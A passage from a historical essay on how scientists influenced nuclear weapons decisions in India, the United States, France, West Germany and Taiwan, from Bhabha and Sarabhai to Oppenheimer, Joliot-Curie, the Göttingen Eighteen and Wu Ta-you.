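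Three months later, he privately gave a much higher figure to Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy (Sarkar 2022). Sarkar's *Ploughshares and Swords*, a history of the program based on archives in several countries, also describes a British government panel that studied the question in 1966.

| Who gave the figure | What it covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bhabha on the radio, October 1964 | One 10-kiloton device at the American price | $350,000 |
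| Bhabha on the radio, October 1964 | Fifty atomic bombs | Under $21 million |
| Bhabha to Wiesner, January 1965 | Making and testing one crude device | About $10 million |
| British panel, 1966 | One test, using India's existing plants | About $2.8 million |

Bhabha told Wiesner that a single device would cost about half of what he had publicly said fifty would cost. The British estimate was lower because the civilian program had already paid for the reactor and the plant that would supply the plutonium. The panel thought India could not soon afford long-range bombers or missiles. Bhabha was therefore right that one explosion would be fairly cheap, but badly wrong about the cost of an arsenal, which he had offered as a deterrent.

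His timetable was no better. The reprocessing plant at Trombay opened in January 1965 but worked poorly, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive estimates that India did not have enough plutonium for one device until about 1969.

### How the estimate changed Shastri's position

Shastri opposed the bomb on moral and economic grounds, and Bhabha's figures weakened the economic argument. In early November 1964 most speakers at a meeting of the ruling Congress party wanted India to build the bomb, but the meeting adopted a resolution for peaceful uses only. On 27 November the right-wing Jana Sangh party introduced a motion in parliament to manufacture nuclear weapons, and its supporters used Bhabha's numbers against the prime minister. Shastri replied that American costs did not apply to India. Two members, one a communist and one from a right-wing party, asked him to stop Bhabha and other scientists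 from making such statements in public.

The government defeated the motion, but Shastri's position had shifted. He told parliament that Bhabha wanted to develop nuclear devices as far as possible for peaceful purposes, and Shastri did not object. The Trombay laboratory then began a study of underground explosions. Sarkar dates its start to about November 1964, while Ji puts Shastri's authorisation in 1965. The CIA regarded the project as a compromise that let opponents of the bomb keep India's public position and assured supporters that no time would be lost.

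It is hard to say how much of this was Bhabha's doing, because his broadcast came so soon after the Chinese test. In a secret cable, *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs*, Plimsoll (1964) told the Australian government about two discussions at India's National Defence College. The day after the Chinese test, 25 percent of students and staff favoured an Indian bomb and 75 percent opposed it. By the week of 13 November the proportions had reversed. The test alone can't easily explain this, since everyone at the first discussion already knew about it. Bhabha's broadcast came between the two discussions, but so did weeks of argument in the press and the Congress party. The commandant still thought the main argument against a bomb was the cost and complexity of delivering it, which Bhabha had left out.

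The compromise is better evidence of Bhabha's influence. Shastri needed a position between refusing the bomb and building it, and he adopted Bhabha's idea of a peaceful nuclear explosion. This needed the same device as a bomb, so Trombay could do the most important weapons research without the government deciding to build a weapon.

### Sarabhai's objections and their limits

Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966, less than two weeks apart. Indira Gandhi, Nehru's daughter, became prime minister, and in May she appointed Sarabhai, a physicist who had founded India's space program under Bhabha, to lead the commission. Ji finds that the prime minister's office favoured Sarabhai from the start, although earlier historians thought the government had first approached the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar. If the office knew Sarabhai's views on the bomb, it was choosing restraint,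 and Gandhi deserves some of the credit that usually goes to him.

Sarabhai attacked the weakest part of Bhabha's case, its estimate of what a bomb would cost. At a press conference on 1 June 1966 he called a bomb without a full defence system a "paper tiger". The Trombay physicist Raja Ramanna remembered him saying that anyone can name a price for two yards of cloth, but nobody can make it without a loom or a mill. According to the nuclear engineer M. R. Srinivasan's recollections in DailyO, Bhabha had authorised a small group to study a peaceful nuclear explosion, but Sarabhai said it was not a priority.

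However, Sarabhai was not the pacifist that later admirers made him. Sarkar calls his supposed Gandhian aversion to nuclear weapons "more hagiographic than real", and she has good evidence:

- In June 1966 he asked visiting American scientists about blocking the Himalayan passes with radioactive waste. When one of them warned that melting snow would carry it into Indian rivers, he suggested sealing the waste in ceramics.
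- He repeatedly defended India's right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, although the Americans had told him they made no distinction between these and weapons.
- He assigned engineers to rocket work that was also useful for missiles, and in 1968 he had two of them develop take-off boosters for military aircraft, based on a Soviet engine.
- In September 1971 he told a conference in Vienna that his department was developing the engineering for peaceful explosives.

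Sarkar thinks Sarabhai objected to an explosives project mainly for practical reasons. It would have taken money from the department's budget, which also paid for the space program, and foreign partners might have stopped sharing technology if they suspected a bomb. Rediff, drawing on Amrita Shah's biography, also reports a suggestion that he worried about the effect on space research after the United States warned India in 1970. His worry about foreign partners was reasonable, since exporting countries restricted sales of nuclear technology after India's 1974 test, including to Argentina. This makes him a Brake on the project until about 1968, but a much weaker one afterwards.

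### What Ramanna's group continued

According to The Wire, most of the senior people Sarabhai inherited wanted to show that India could design and test a nuclear weapon. A journalist who interviewed Trombay's leading physicists recalled in Deccan Herald's *Remembering Homi Bhabha* that they were fiercely loyal to Bhabha's memory. Sethna, then director of the laboratory, encouraged Ramanna to start work on an explosive device.

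It is unclear whether the earlier study ever stopped completely. Sarkar writes that it continued quietly, while Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a new effort under Ramanna. Srinivasan recalled that Rajagopala Chidambaram was in the group Bhabha had authorised, but in the other account Ramanna recruited him later, from molecular biology. Chidambaram had to work out how the density of plutonium changes with temperature and pressure. The group needed this because it planned an implosion device, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a runaway chain reaction starts. One team member said that work on the implosion system started in 1969.

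The group also needed to know how neutrons behave in plutonium. In late 1968 Sarabhai approved a small plutonium-fuelled research reactor called PURNIMA, based on a Soviet design, with Iyengar as chief designer. The group could use it to measure how long a neutron survives before plutonium absorbs it and how well different materials reflect neutrons back. These measurements were as useful for a bomb as for breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they use and which Sarabhai wanted for electricity. Ramanna's group paid for PURNIMA informally, outside the department's budget. Sarkar thinks they did this to avoid scrutiny by the government's Planning Commission and foreign intelligence, and possibly interference by Sarabhai.

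Sarabhai therefore knew about the reactor, and he probably understood its military use. He did not try to stop the explosives work once he found out about it. In the Nuclear Weapon Archive's assessment, he had become at least a moderate supporter of the work by the spring of 1969.

On paper he had every power he needed to stop the work. Ji finds that decisions by the prime minister's office protected his authority from outsiders, but this did not help him control his own staff. He was also running the space program, traveling between five cities and at times working 17 or 18 hours a day, so he could hardly supervise a small group of physicists who had a civil explanation for much of their work.

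The journalist Raj Chengappa gives a simpler reason. He claims that Gandhi approved the new effort directly, at the urging of her secretary P. N. Haksar, and told Sarabhai not to interfere. If so, Sarabhai could only have resigned or appealed to the public. No document seems to confirm this, and people who had worked around their chairman would have had a motive to say that the prime minister supported them. But the claim fits what happened next. By 1970, according to Shah's biography, Gandhi was moving towards an explosion despite her doubts about a weapons program.

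### From Sarabhai's death to the test

Sarabhai died in December 1971, weeks after India defeated Pakistan in the war that created Bangladesh. Sethna took over the commission and Ramanna became director of the laboratory. PURNIMA started up in mid-1972, and Gandhi is thought to have given formal approval for an explosion that autumn. Sarkar could find no record of the decision. The record may still be secret, or the decision may never have been written down.

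A defence laboratory in Chandigarh then helped Trombay design the explosives around the plutonium core, and another in Pune developed the detonators. Plutonium remained scarce because the reprocessing plant kept breaking down, so the department shut down PURNIMA to save its fuel.

In May 1973 Ramanna asked an army engineer regiment to dig a shaft in the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, for what he called a "seismic experiment". The engineers refused because they had no experience of digging shafts and did not want to get involved with civilian scientists. They started only in October, after the chief of the army staff told their commander that Gandhi herself had given the order. A well collapsed in November, killing one person, and in January 1974 the diggers hit water and had to start again elsewhere. The explosion, planned for February, took place on 18 May, about 100 metres underground.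 The department put its yield at 12 kilotons, although other estimates were as low as 8.

Very few people knew the whole plan, and most scientists knew only about their own tasks. Sagan reports that the defence minister learned of the test about ten days before it and the foreign minister 48 hours before, and that Gandhi consulted neither. Nobody asked the armed forces how a bomb would fit into their plans. Gandhi had gone around her ministers before. When her cabinet refused to pay for a long-range missile project in June 1972, she funded it from money under her own control.

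This secrecy suited the scientists. A defence minister might have asked what the device was for, and a finance minister what would come after it. With both ministers absent, the main experts present were Sethna and Ramanna, who also most wanted the test.

### Perkovich and Abraham against the security explanation

In his history *India's Nuclear Bomb*, Perkovich gives scientists much of the credit for the 1974 test. In his account, Bhabha and his successors at Trombay kept pushing for an explosion, while prime ministers with moral and economic doubts slowed them down but never ruled it out. In *The Road to Pokharan*, the physicist Shivaji Sondhi sums up the book's message by calling India "a bureaucracy in possession of a civilization". Perkovich also argues that India's history contradicts the leading theories of why states want the bomb.

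Abraham (1998), in *The Making of the Indian Atomic Bomb*, goes further and claims that the explosions had nothing to do with national security as usually understood. He looks instead at what atomic energy meant to a newly independent state whose leaders saw mastering it as proof that the country was modern. He also thinks the scientific and political elite tacitly agreed from early on that the work did not all have to be peaceful. *A 'cultural' bomb?*, a review in Down To Earth, called this argument strange.

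Many others, including the American Nuclear Museum, give the more familiar explanation that conflict with China first prompted India to build a bomb. India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. China threatened to open a second front during India's war with Pakistan in 1965, had a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead by 1966, and tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Gandhi told French president Charles de Gaulle in April 1967 that India was too concerned about China to give up the option of nuclear weapons. Scientists were not the only people calling for a bomb. In November 1964, officials in the foreign ministry's China division wrote a paper calling for one, but their superiors rejected it.

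This is enough to refute the strong form of Abraham's claim. A prime minister who tells another head of government in a letter that she fears China is thinking about security in the ordinary sense. She may also have used China as a respectable reason for a decision she had made on other grounds, but the threat was real.

But the security explanation does not fit the timing well. India exploded its device almost ten years after China's first test. A lack of plutonium explains the wait until about 1969, but not the five years after that. India then waited until 1998 to test again, which is odd for a country arming itself against China. The reprocessing plant also counts against this explanation, because it opened only three months after the Chinese test, so Bhabha must have begun building it well before. China's test gave him a better argument for using a capability he was already creating.

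The American ambassador, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, offered a third explanation, that Gandhi wanted to distract the public from a threatened rail strike. She had jailed thousands of union leaders over it a month before the test. Popularity at home may have been one of her reasons, but the strike cannot have been, since the army had started digging seven months earlier and the test was originally due in February.

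Perkovich's account fits this record best, provided that China's influence is given enough weight. Fear of China made Indian politicians unwilling to give up the weapons option, and would probably have led to some kind of explosives research even without Bhabha. The scientists had more influence over when and how India used the option. They built the plutonium plant early, proposed a peaceful explosion when Shastri needed a compromise, and had a device almost ready when Gandhi wanted one. Without them, India might still have built a bomb, but probably not by 1974.

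### How much one objector at the top could do

India did not test a device during the five and a half years Sarabhai led the commission, but he cannot be credited with the whole delay. For roughly the first three years, India had too little plutonium for a device, so even Bhabha could not have tested one. An Indian ambassador later told French officials that India had been ready since 1967, but that is very unlikely if the plutonium estimate is even roughly correct.

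Sarabhai may have mattered more between 1969 and 1971. India then had about enough plutonium for one device, and Gandhi was becoming more interested, yet formal approval seems to have come only in the year after he died. Sarkar thinks his death removed a key obstacle. But other things changed at about the same time. The PURNIMA reactor started working, the victory over Pakistan left Gandhi at the height of her power, and American support for Pakistan in the war had damaged India's relations with Washington, so American objections carried less weight. Sarabhai probably delayed the test by a year or two at most, and perhaps not at all.

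Sarabhai could deny the project money and official standing, but he left the group together and the plutonium plant running because both served his plans for nuclear power. Doing more would have meant breaking up a team of admired physicists and giving up PURNIMA, which he wanted for his breeder reactors. He would also have needed Gandhi's support, which he was losing by 1970. Bhabha had also disagreed with his prime minister, but he wanted permission to begin something, and Shastri could grant a small part of it without much political damage. Sarabhai needed the government to keep refusing while his own staff made the project easier to approve.

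## Open refusal by senior scientists in France, the United States and West Germany

Vikram Sarabhai had doubts about an Indian nuclear explosive and kept his post until he died. Between 1949 and 1957, senior scientists in the United States, France and West Germany objected to nuclear weapons much more bluntly. Several of them had won Nobel Prizes, and their governments depended on expert help, so their cases are a good test of how much influence an eminent objector could have.

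### The American advisers and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. One proposed American response was a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", in which a fission bomb would ignite a much larger fusion reaction in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to begin an all-out effort to develop one. The committee's chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the war. Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, and all eight advised against such an effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

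They still supported several other nuclear weapons. In the same report, they urged the commission to look into producing more fissile material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield. Under the definitions used here, they were both a Brake and Advocates, depending on the weapon.

The committee's technical doubts were serious but not decisive. The Super would probably need tritium, a form of hydrogen that reactors had to produce, and only a full test could show whether a design worked. Even so, the committee gave an imaginative and concerted effort a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. The members worried more that a working design would have no limit on its explosive power, since adding cheap deuterium would always increase it. They expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, which would devastate hundreds of square miles.

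Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the Super. They argued that using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built one, they thought, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. They also argued that the United States could set an example by holding back, and so limit "the totality of war".

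The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate opinion that used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but made a weaker commitment. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought the United States would very probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

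### The campaign for the Super and Truman's decision

Supporters of the Super began organising before the committee met. Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea since 1942, tried to recruit other physicists. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, went to Washington with his colleague Luis Alvarez to win over officials and members of Congress. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, pressed the others in October and wrote to President Harry Truman in November. Lawrence's group also hoped to build the reactors that would make tritium, while Oppenheimer's committee suggested that another laboratory, Argonne, design them. The Super's supporters resemble the coalitions Sagan describes, though the Soviet test would have given them a strong argument in any case.

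The commissioners were divided. In a report reprinted in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission (1949) told Truman that it could not settle the question, although it normally decided on new weapons after consulting the Department of Defense. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, agreed with the advisers. He wanted the United States to announce that it would not build the Super, to make more fission weapons, and to reopen the search for international control. In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent a critique of the advisers' military arguments. On 31 January, three months after the committee's report, Truman directed the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

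The advisers had objected in secret, and most of their report remained classified until 1974. They had asked the government to release enough information for a public statement of policy, but Truman announced his decision without such a statement. He therefore never had to answer their moral argument in public, and they had no support from voters or legislators when he rejected it.

Their advice probably delayed the program by three months at most. Truman had Teller, Lawrence's laboratory and Los Alamos to do the work, and some of the objectors helped too. Fermi worked on calculations for the weapon at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist who had turned down Teller's first invitation, joined later. The program lacked a good design at first. Bethe testified in 1954 that there had been no clear technical plan when Truman decided, and that new calculations soon made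 the early optimism look very shaky. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable approach in 1951, which Oppenheimer later called "technically sweet". The first test took place in November 1952.

The physicist Herbert York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition had been basically correct. His opinion carries some weight because he was the first director of Livermore, a laboratory founded in 1952 largely to speed up work on hydrogen bombs. However, the committee was too hopeful about Soviet progress. Its majority thought it by no means certain that the Soviet Union would produce a Super within a decade, but the Soviet Union tested one in November 1955.

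### The removal of Oppenheimer's clearance

In the spring of 1952, FBI agents collected statements about Oppenheimer from supporters of the hydrogen bomb, including Teller and the chemist Kenneth Pitzer. The Atomic Energy Commission, by then chaired by Lewis Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance (his permission to see secret information) in December 1953, more than four years after the report. The charges cited both his Communist associations before and during the war and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

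At the hearing in April 1954, the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, used the 1949 report against Oppenheimer. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said that the committee had not meant its opposition to be unqualified and permanent. Robb then read him the majority's sentence that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the whole program, not only a crash effort. He also had trouble defending his claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous. The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe during the meeting but had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he would reluctantly support the program.

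Several of the other advisers defended Oppenheimer. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the hearing transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), includes Rabi's remark that Oppenheimer was only a consultant, and that a government that did not want his advice could simply stop consulting him. The government could indeed have ended Oppenheimer's influence that way, without a hearing. Teller, however, testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands. The commission voted four to one against restoring the clearance on 29 June 1954, just before Oppenheimer's consulting contract expired. The US Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022.

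Opposing the Super did not by itself end a scientist's career. Rabi succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman, and Conant became the American high commissioner in West Germany. In April 1950, however, a group of chemists blocked Conant's expected election as president of the National Academy of Sciences. The group included Wendell Latimer of Berkeley, who strongly supported the Super and later testified against Oppenheimer, though the chemists may have had other grievances. Oppenheimer's past associations made him easier to attack than his colleagues.

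### Joliot-Curie's refusal and dismissal

The official mission of France's atomic energy commission (CEA), founded in October 1945, was to develop the use of atomic energy in national defence as well as in science and industry, according to the Nuclear Museum. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry with his wife, Irène, was its high commissioner, in charge of all scientific and technical work. He had joined the Communist Party during the German occupation, when Communists were prominent in the Resistance. France's first reactor, Zoé, started up under his direction in December 1948, and the American press soon attacked it as a Communist's reactor.

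On 5 April 1950 Joliot-Curie told a congress of the French Communist Party that progressive and communist scientists would not give "a jot of their science" to a war against the Soviet Union. The American Institute of Physics quotes him telling friends that if the government did not fire him after this, he did not know what more it needed. Prime Minister Georges Bidault dismissed him on 28 April. Irène Joliot-Curie lost her post as a commissioner a few months later.

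Time magazine reported Bidault's political reason, that Joliot-Curie's public statements and unreserved acceptance of the party's resolutions made it impossible to keep him. Physics Today's *France's Oppenheimer* (2025) adds two other pressures, a growing French lobby for nuclear weapons and, according to the historian Lawrence Scheinman, a probable fear among policymakers that the United States might cut its aid. These motives are hard to separate, partly because Joliot-Curie opposed nuclear weapons in general and had backed the Stockholm Appeal, an international call to ban them, but in April refused on behalf of one side in the Cold War. The government could therefore treat him as a disloyal official without debating whether France should have a bomb.

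He kept his chair at the Collège de France, but colleagues who had once sought him out at conferences now avoided him. In 1955 he helped start the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a warning about nuclear war signed by eleven scientists and intellectuals. That year he and his wife were not invited to a major international conference on peaceful atomic energy.

### How France approached a bomb without announcing it

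In 1951 the government appointed the physicist Francis Perrin as high commissioner and Pierre Guillaumat, an engineer and senior fuel official, as administrator. A CEA chronology (2025) records that the junior minister Félix Gaillard presented the commission's first five-year plan in 1952. The plan centred on plutonium, which had a respectable civil use as fuel for breeder reactors. From 1953 the commission built three reactors and a plutonium extraction plant at Marcoule, in the south of France. The reactors also supplied electricity. The military purpose of the plutonium remained confidential until 1958, according to *The technological priorities of French nuclear power* in Reflets de la physique.

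Secret preparations for a weapon began in late 1954, under Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France. Theatrum Belli's *la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire militaire* lists a commission on military applications in October and a committee on nuclear explosives in November. Mendès France then set up a weapons office inside the CEA with the deliberately vague name Bureau of General Studies. Billaud, who joined it that year, recalled that it had only five employees, under army colonel Albert Buchalet. The CEA and the armed forces signed their first agreement on military work in 1955 and another in 1956.

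The CEA answered directly to the prime minister and had unusual freedom, which Billaud thought let it pursue a steady course even though French governments in that decade often lasted less than a year. The historian Gabrielle Hecht similarly argues in *Political Designs* that engineers and managers built their own political aims into the reactors, which then shaped national policy, partly because governments were so unstable. Once Marcoule was producing plutonium, a minister who wanted a bomb had far fewer decisions left to make.

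In February 1957 Prime Minister Guy Mollet told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that France would have nuclear bombs within five years. In April 1958 Gaillard, by then prime minister, ordered preparations for a test in early 1960. Charles de Gaulle returned to power that June and kept to the schedule, and the first French bomb exploded in the Sahara in February 1960.

Some CEA staff reportedly petitioned against military work in the mid-1950s. If they did, it had no visible effect, since the weapons office grew and the agreements with the armed forces went ahead. A petition was unlikely to achieve much because the first stage needed only a few willing specialists, and most other employees could continue work with a civil purpose.

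Joliot-Curie was probably also a weak brake. He kept the CEA away from weapons while he ran it, but France could not have produced enough plutonium for a weapon before 1950 because the Zoé reactor had almost no power output. The two heavy-water reactors planned as the next step would have produced more. The government made a weapons program easier to start by removing him, but it might well have started one despite his opposition once it had the plutonium.

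### What provoked the Göttingen declaration

Under the Paris treaties, which came into force in May 1955, Adenauer had renounced the production of atomic, biological and chemical weapons on West German territory. The country could still equip its new army, the Bundeswehr, with weapons made elsewhere. Whether to do so became an urgent question in July 1956, when news broke of an American plan to cut troops in Europe and rely more on nuclear weapons.

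Elisabeth Kraus interviewed surviving signers of the declaration and described its origins in a 2007 article in Physik Journal. Many of the country's leading physicists sat on a working group that advised Franz Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic affairs (no relation of Lewis Strauss). Over wine after meetings, Strauss let them see that he wanted German nuclear weapons. When he became defence minister in October 1956, the physicists feared that the government might use its new research centre at Karlsruhe for weapons work. Otto Haxel suspected that Strauss was planning joint production with France, and Strauss did negotiate with France and Italy about joint nuclear weapons work in 1957 and 1958, until de Gaulle ended the talks.

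On 19 November 1956 members of the group wrote to Strauss and the new atomic minister, Siegfried Balke, that none of them would help to produce nuclear weapons. They asked for a binding assurance that their fears were groundless and warned that they would speak out if they did not get one. They wanted to refuse early so that nobody could call them traitors for refusing an order later. Strauss received them on 29 January 1957, shouted at them and threatened them with the law on treason. He then told them that the government did not want weapons under national control, but that Western Europe needed a nuclear force equal to the Soviet one. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said the physicists left silenced but not convinced.

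They disagreed about what to do next. Haxel and three others, including Wolfgang Gentner, who had protected Joliot-Curie in occupied Paris, thought the letter was enough. Weizsäcker, Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of nuclear fission, wanted a public statement. Adenauer settled the argument on 5 April, when he told the press that tactical nuclear weapons were "nothing more than the development of the artillery" (as translated in Kuoppamäki, 2007, *50 Years of Anti-Nuke*). Physicists who had been reluctant to enter politics now felt they had to correct his factual error.

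### What the eighteen pledged, and how Adenauer answered

Weizsäcker drafted the text, and eighteen physicists and chemists published it on 12 April 1957. Four of them, Hahn, Heisenberg, Max Born and Max von Laue, had won Nobel Prizes. In the English version in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, the signers wrote that each tactical weapon had an effect similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb, and that hydrogen bombs could probably wipe out the West German population. They advised a small country like theirs to give up nuclear weapons of every kind. All eighteen refused to take part in producing, testing or using such weapons, though they wanted to continue working on peaceful nuclear energy.

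They made no proposals to the great powers and conceded that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace for the time being, so their pledge was narrower than a general condemnation. The pledge also distinguished the declaration from the Swedish petition of 1958, most of whose signers had no skills that a bomb project needed.

Adenauer replied the same afternoon that the advice to renounce nuclear weapons had nothing to do with scientific knowledge and was purely a matter of foreign and military policy. Franz Josef Strauss called the declaration a reckless experiment. But a federal election was five months away, and Adenauer wanted to end the quarrel quickly. On 17 April he invited five of the signers to hear two generals explain the military situation. In a joint statement afterwards, the government said it would still not produce its own nuclear weapons and so had no reason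 to ask scientists for help. The physicists said their main aim had not been to keep only West Germany out of a general disaster.

The government conceded very little, since it had already made the same promise in a treaty. Some signers had also explained that nobody had asked them to build a bomb. In early May the cabinet secretly agreed to an American plan to equip NATO armies with nuclear delivery systems while the United States kept control of them. Bundeswehr units began nuclear training in spring 1958 and had short-range nuclear missiles by summer 1963.

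### The effect on West German opinion

Support for a nuclear-armed Bundeswehr fell from 32 percent in March 1956 to 17 percent in April 1957, the month of the declaration, while opposition rose from 49 to 64 percent. These figures come from polls cited in party minutes published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation linked to Adenauer's Christian Democrats. Because the polls were thirteen months apart, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the physicists.

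Adenauer thought the physicists had achieved almost nothing. On 11 May he told his party's executive that reports from what were probably hundreds of meetings showed that the declaration had had no effect. He said the mood had changed suddenly after 23 April, when Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and theologian, warned of nuclear dangers in a radio broadcast from Oslo. Adenauer was speaking in private and had asked whether anyone could overhear, so he had little reason to disguise his view. But the two appeals came only eleven days apart, and the physicists may have prepared people to listen to Schweitzer. One minister at the same meeting said he had overheard strangers in the street discussing the "Göttingen Eighteen".

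The party leaders then looked for scientists of their own. The interior minister, Gerhard Schröder, wanted to bring together everyone willing to help, and said three experts had already agreed to state that protection against nuclear attack was possible. Adenauer hoped a physicist would contradict Schweitzer at the coming party congress. Somebody suggested a professor from Karlsruhe, but two colleagues objected that using an unknown professor would only look like an attempt to play down the danger.

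Despite public opposition, Adenauer won the September 1957 election, which the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2008) calls his greatest victory. The University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”* links the declaration to the nationwide mass movement against nuclear weapons the following year, but the movement did not stop the nuclear training either.

Kraus reports in Physik Journal that the signers were satisfied, because the government had publicly ruled out making nuclear weapons and their institutes were safe from military work. But according to Greschat (2000), Weizsäcker, himself a signer, spoke in 1961 of the declaration's practical failure. Both views can be right if they refer to different aims. The physicists protected themselves from having to build nuclear weapons, but failed to keep American ones away from the Bundeswehr. The treaty and the alliance explain most of West Germany's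 restraint on production, so the declaration acted as a brake mainly by making a later change of policy more embarrassing.

### Willing replacements and the price of objecting

The American government had no trouble finding replacements, because a rival group of first-rate physicists was already campaigning for the work. France had fewer specialists, but it could start with only a new high commissioner who did not obstruct the work, a capable administrator and five people in a secret office.

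West Germany never tried to recruit anyone for a bomb, so the pledge was not tested. It might have been harder to get around than the French or American objections, because almost all the leaders of a small field had signed it, including people who trained the younger physicists a project would have needed. Still, the government had money and the country had plenty of engineers, so a few determined people could probably have begun, as they did in France. Adenauer's party, by contrast, needed a scientist whom the public would believe over Hahn or Schweitzer, which required more than competence.

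What scientists risked by objecting depended largely on what the government could take away. Oppenheimer's influence depended on a security clearance and Joliot-Curie's on a government appointment, and both men had Communist ties that gave their opponents a reason to act. The Göttingen signers mostly held university chairs or led research institutes, and Kraus describes no reprisals against them apart from the threat of treason charges. They had also refused before anyone gave them an order, which made their refusal much safer but also allowed Adenauer to accept it without changing his plans.

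## Taiwan: an adviser's objection and an insider's disclosure

Within two years of China's first atomic test in October 1964, Chiang Kai-shek, the president of Taiwan, had his defence ministry working towards a bomb. Wu Ta-you, a physicist who advised Chiang, argued against the ministry's main plan in a confidential report in 1967. Chang Hsien-yi, a nuclear engineer inside the program, passed its secrets in the 1980s to the United States, which could force Taiwan to stop, and fled there in January 1988. Both men acted as brakes on the program, but Wu had to persuade the president who wanted it.

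### The plan Wu reviewed

The ministry's research centre, the Chungshan Institute, called its plan the Hsin Chu Program. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it included buying a heavy-water reactor, a plant to make heavy water and a plant to separate plutonium. The West German company Siemens estimated that it could design and build all three for $120 million. A signed agreement for a 50-megawatt reactor already existed, according to the U.S. Embassy in Taipei's *GRC Plans for Purchase of 50 Megawatt Heavy Water Nuclear Power Plant* (1967).

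In June 1966 the U.S. Embassy in Taipei reported that Chiang had overridden an earlier objection from his vice minister of defence, Lieutenant General T'ang Chun-po, who thought a bomb was impractical and beyond Taiwan's means. By 1967 T'ang was in charge of setting up the Chungshan Institute and was discussing its plan with Wu.

*A Footnote to the History of Our Country’s “Nuclear Energy” Policies* (Wu 1988) gives the fullest account of what followed and includes the text of Wu's report. Wu arrived from the United States in early summer 1967 to direct a science committee under Taiwan's National Security Council. The government's leaders had sent him the plan because they found it too technical to judge. Some of his colleagues disliked it but kept quiet because they did not know what the president wanted.

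Wu began with the cost. The ministry proposed to spend $12 million a year for twelve years, relying mostly on the German manufacturer's figures. Wu expected the total to exceed $140 million or $150 million, because people with no experience of such projects had probably left out many expenses. Taiwan's foreign exchange reserves at the time were only a few tens of millions of dollars.

The program also needed thousands of scientists and engineers. The ministry planned to train staff at the contractors' plants and to send about 100 students a year abroad for two or three years. Wu thought this would prepare enough people to run plants that Taiwan had bought, but would not teach them to develop nuclear technology themselves. He compared this to the difference between flying an aircraft and designing one.

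He argued on political grounds that a plutonium plant would make other governments suspect a weapons program, especially since the Chungshan Institute also wanted to build rockets. Taiwan lacked uranium, so it could not risk alarming its suppliers.

He recommended building only the reactor at first, under IAEA inspection, with heavy water from the United States. Taiwan could meanwhile plan how to improve its science education and research, and then find ways to build the other two plants. He also wanted a civilian nuclear energy committee, not the defence ministry, to run the program.

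In the 1967 report, Wu therefore argued for delay and civilian control, and did not reject a bomb outright. He even noted that nobody objected to acquiring nuclear technology for "peace and national defense". He added his strategic objections only when he published the report in 1988. He wrote that Taiwan was too small to survive a nuclear strike and hit back, and that having the bomb would make a Chinese attack more likely. He may have believed this in 1967 and chosen arguments that Chiang was more likely to accept. But by 1988 the program had ended in public embarrassment, so the added note is weak evidence of what he told the president.

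### What Chiang dropped and what continued

On 12 August 1967 the council's secretary general told Wu that he, Chiang and Chiang's son Chiang Ching-kuo had decided to accept every suggestion. The Siemens deal fell through. Burr (1999), in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*, says this was apparently because Wu had convinced Chiang that the plan cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with Washington.

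The American records that Burr published make Wu's influence more believable. In March 1967 the State Department had decided that it could not in good faith block the reactor sale if the contract included IAEA safeguards, so American pressure had not already ended the deal when Wu wrote his report. Wu may also have succeeded where T'ang had failed because he gave Chiang a cheaper way to continue.

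Chiang did continue, and in December 1967 he told Wu that about $30 million a year would go to science and technology, half of it for nuclear energy. That half was more than the $12 million a year in the plan Wu had opposed. Wu never learned whether the government budgeted the money. T'ang became a standing member of the civilian committee that now supervised nuclear development.

In 1969 the government ordered a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor from Canada for the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER). INER had a civilian name but stood on the Chungshan Institute's site. The US embassy reported in 1973 that the new reactor was "considered a military secret", that an admiral controlled it directly, and that it lacked a research program. INER also used equipment from the United States, France, West Germany and other suppliers to build a plutonium chemistry laboratory and a small reprocessing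 facility called a "hot lab".

The military thus obtained much of its original plan piece by piece. Wu's proposals for a single inspected reactor and a civilian committee also made the work look more peaceful. He presumably meant them sincerely, but they suited a government that wanted a weapons option without attracting attention.

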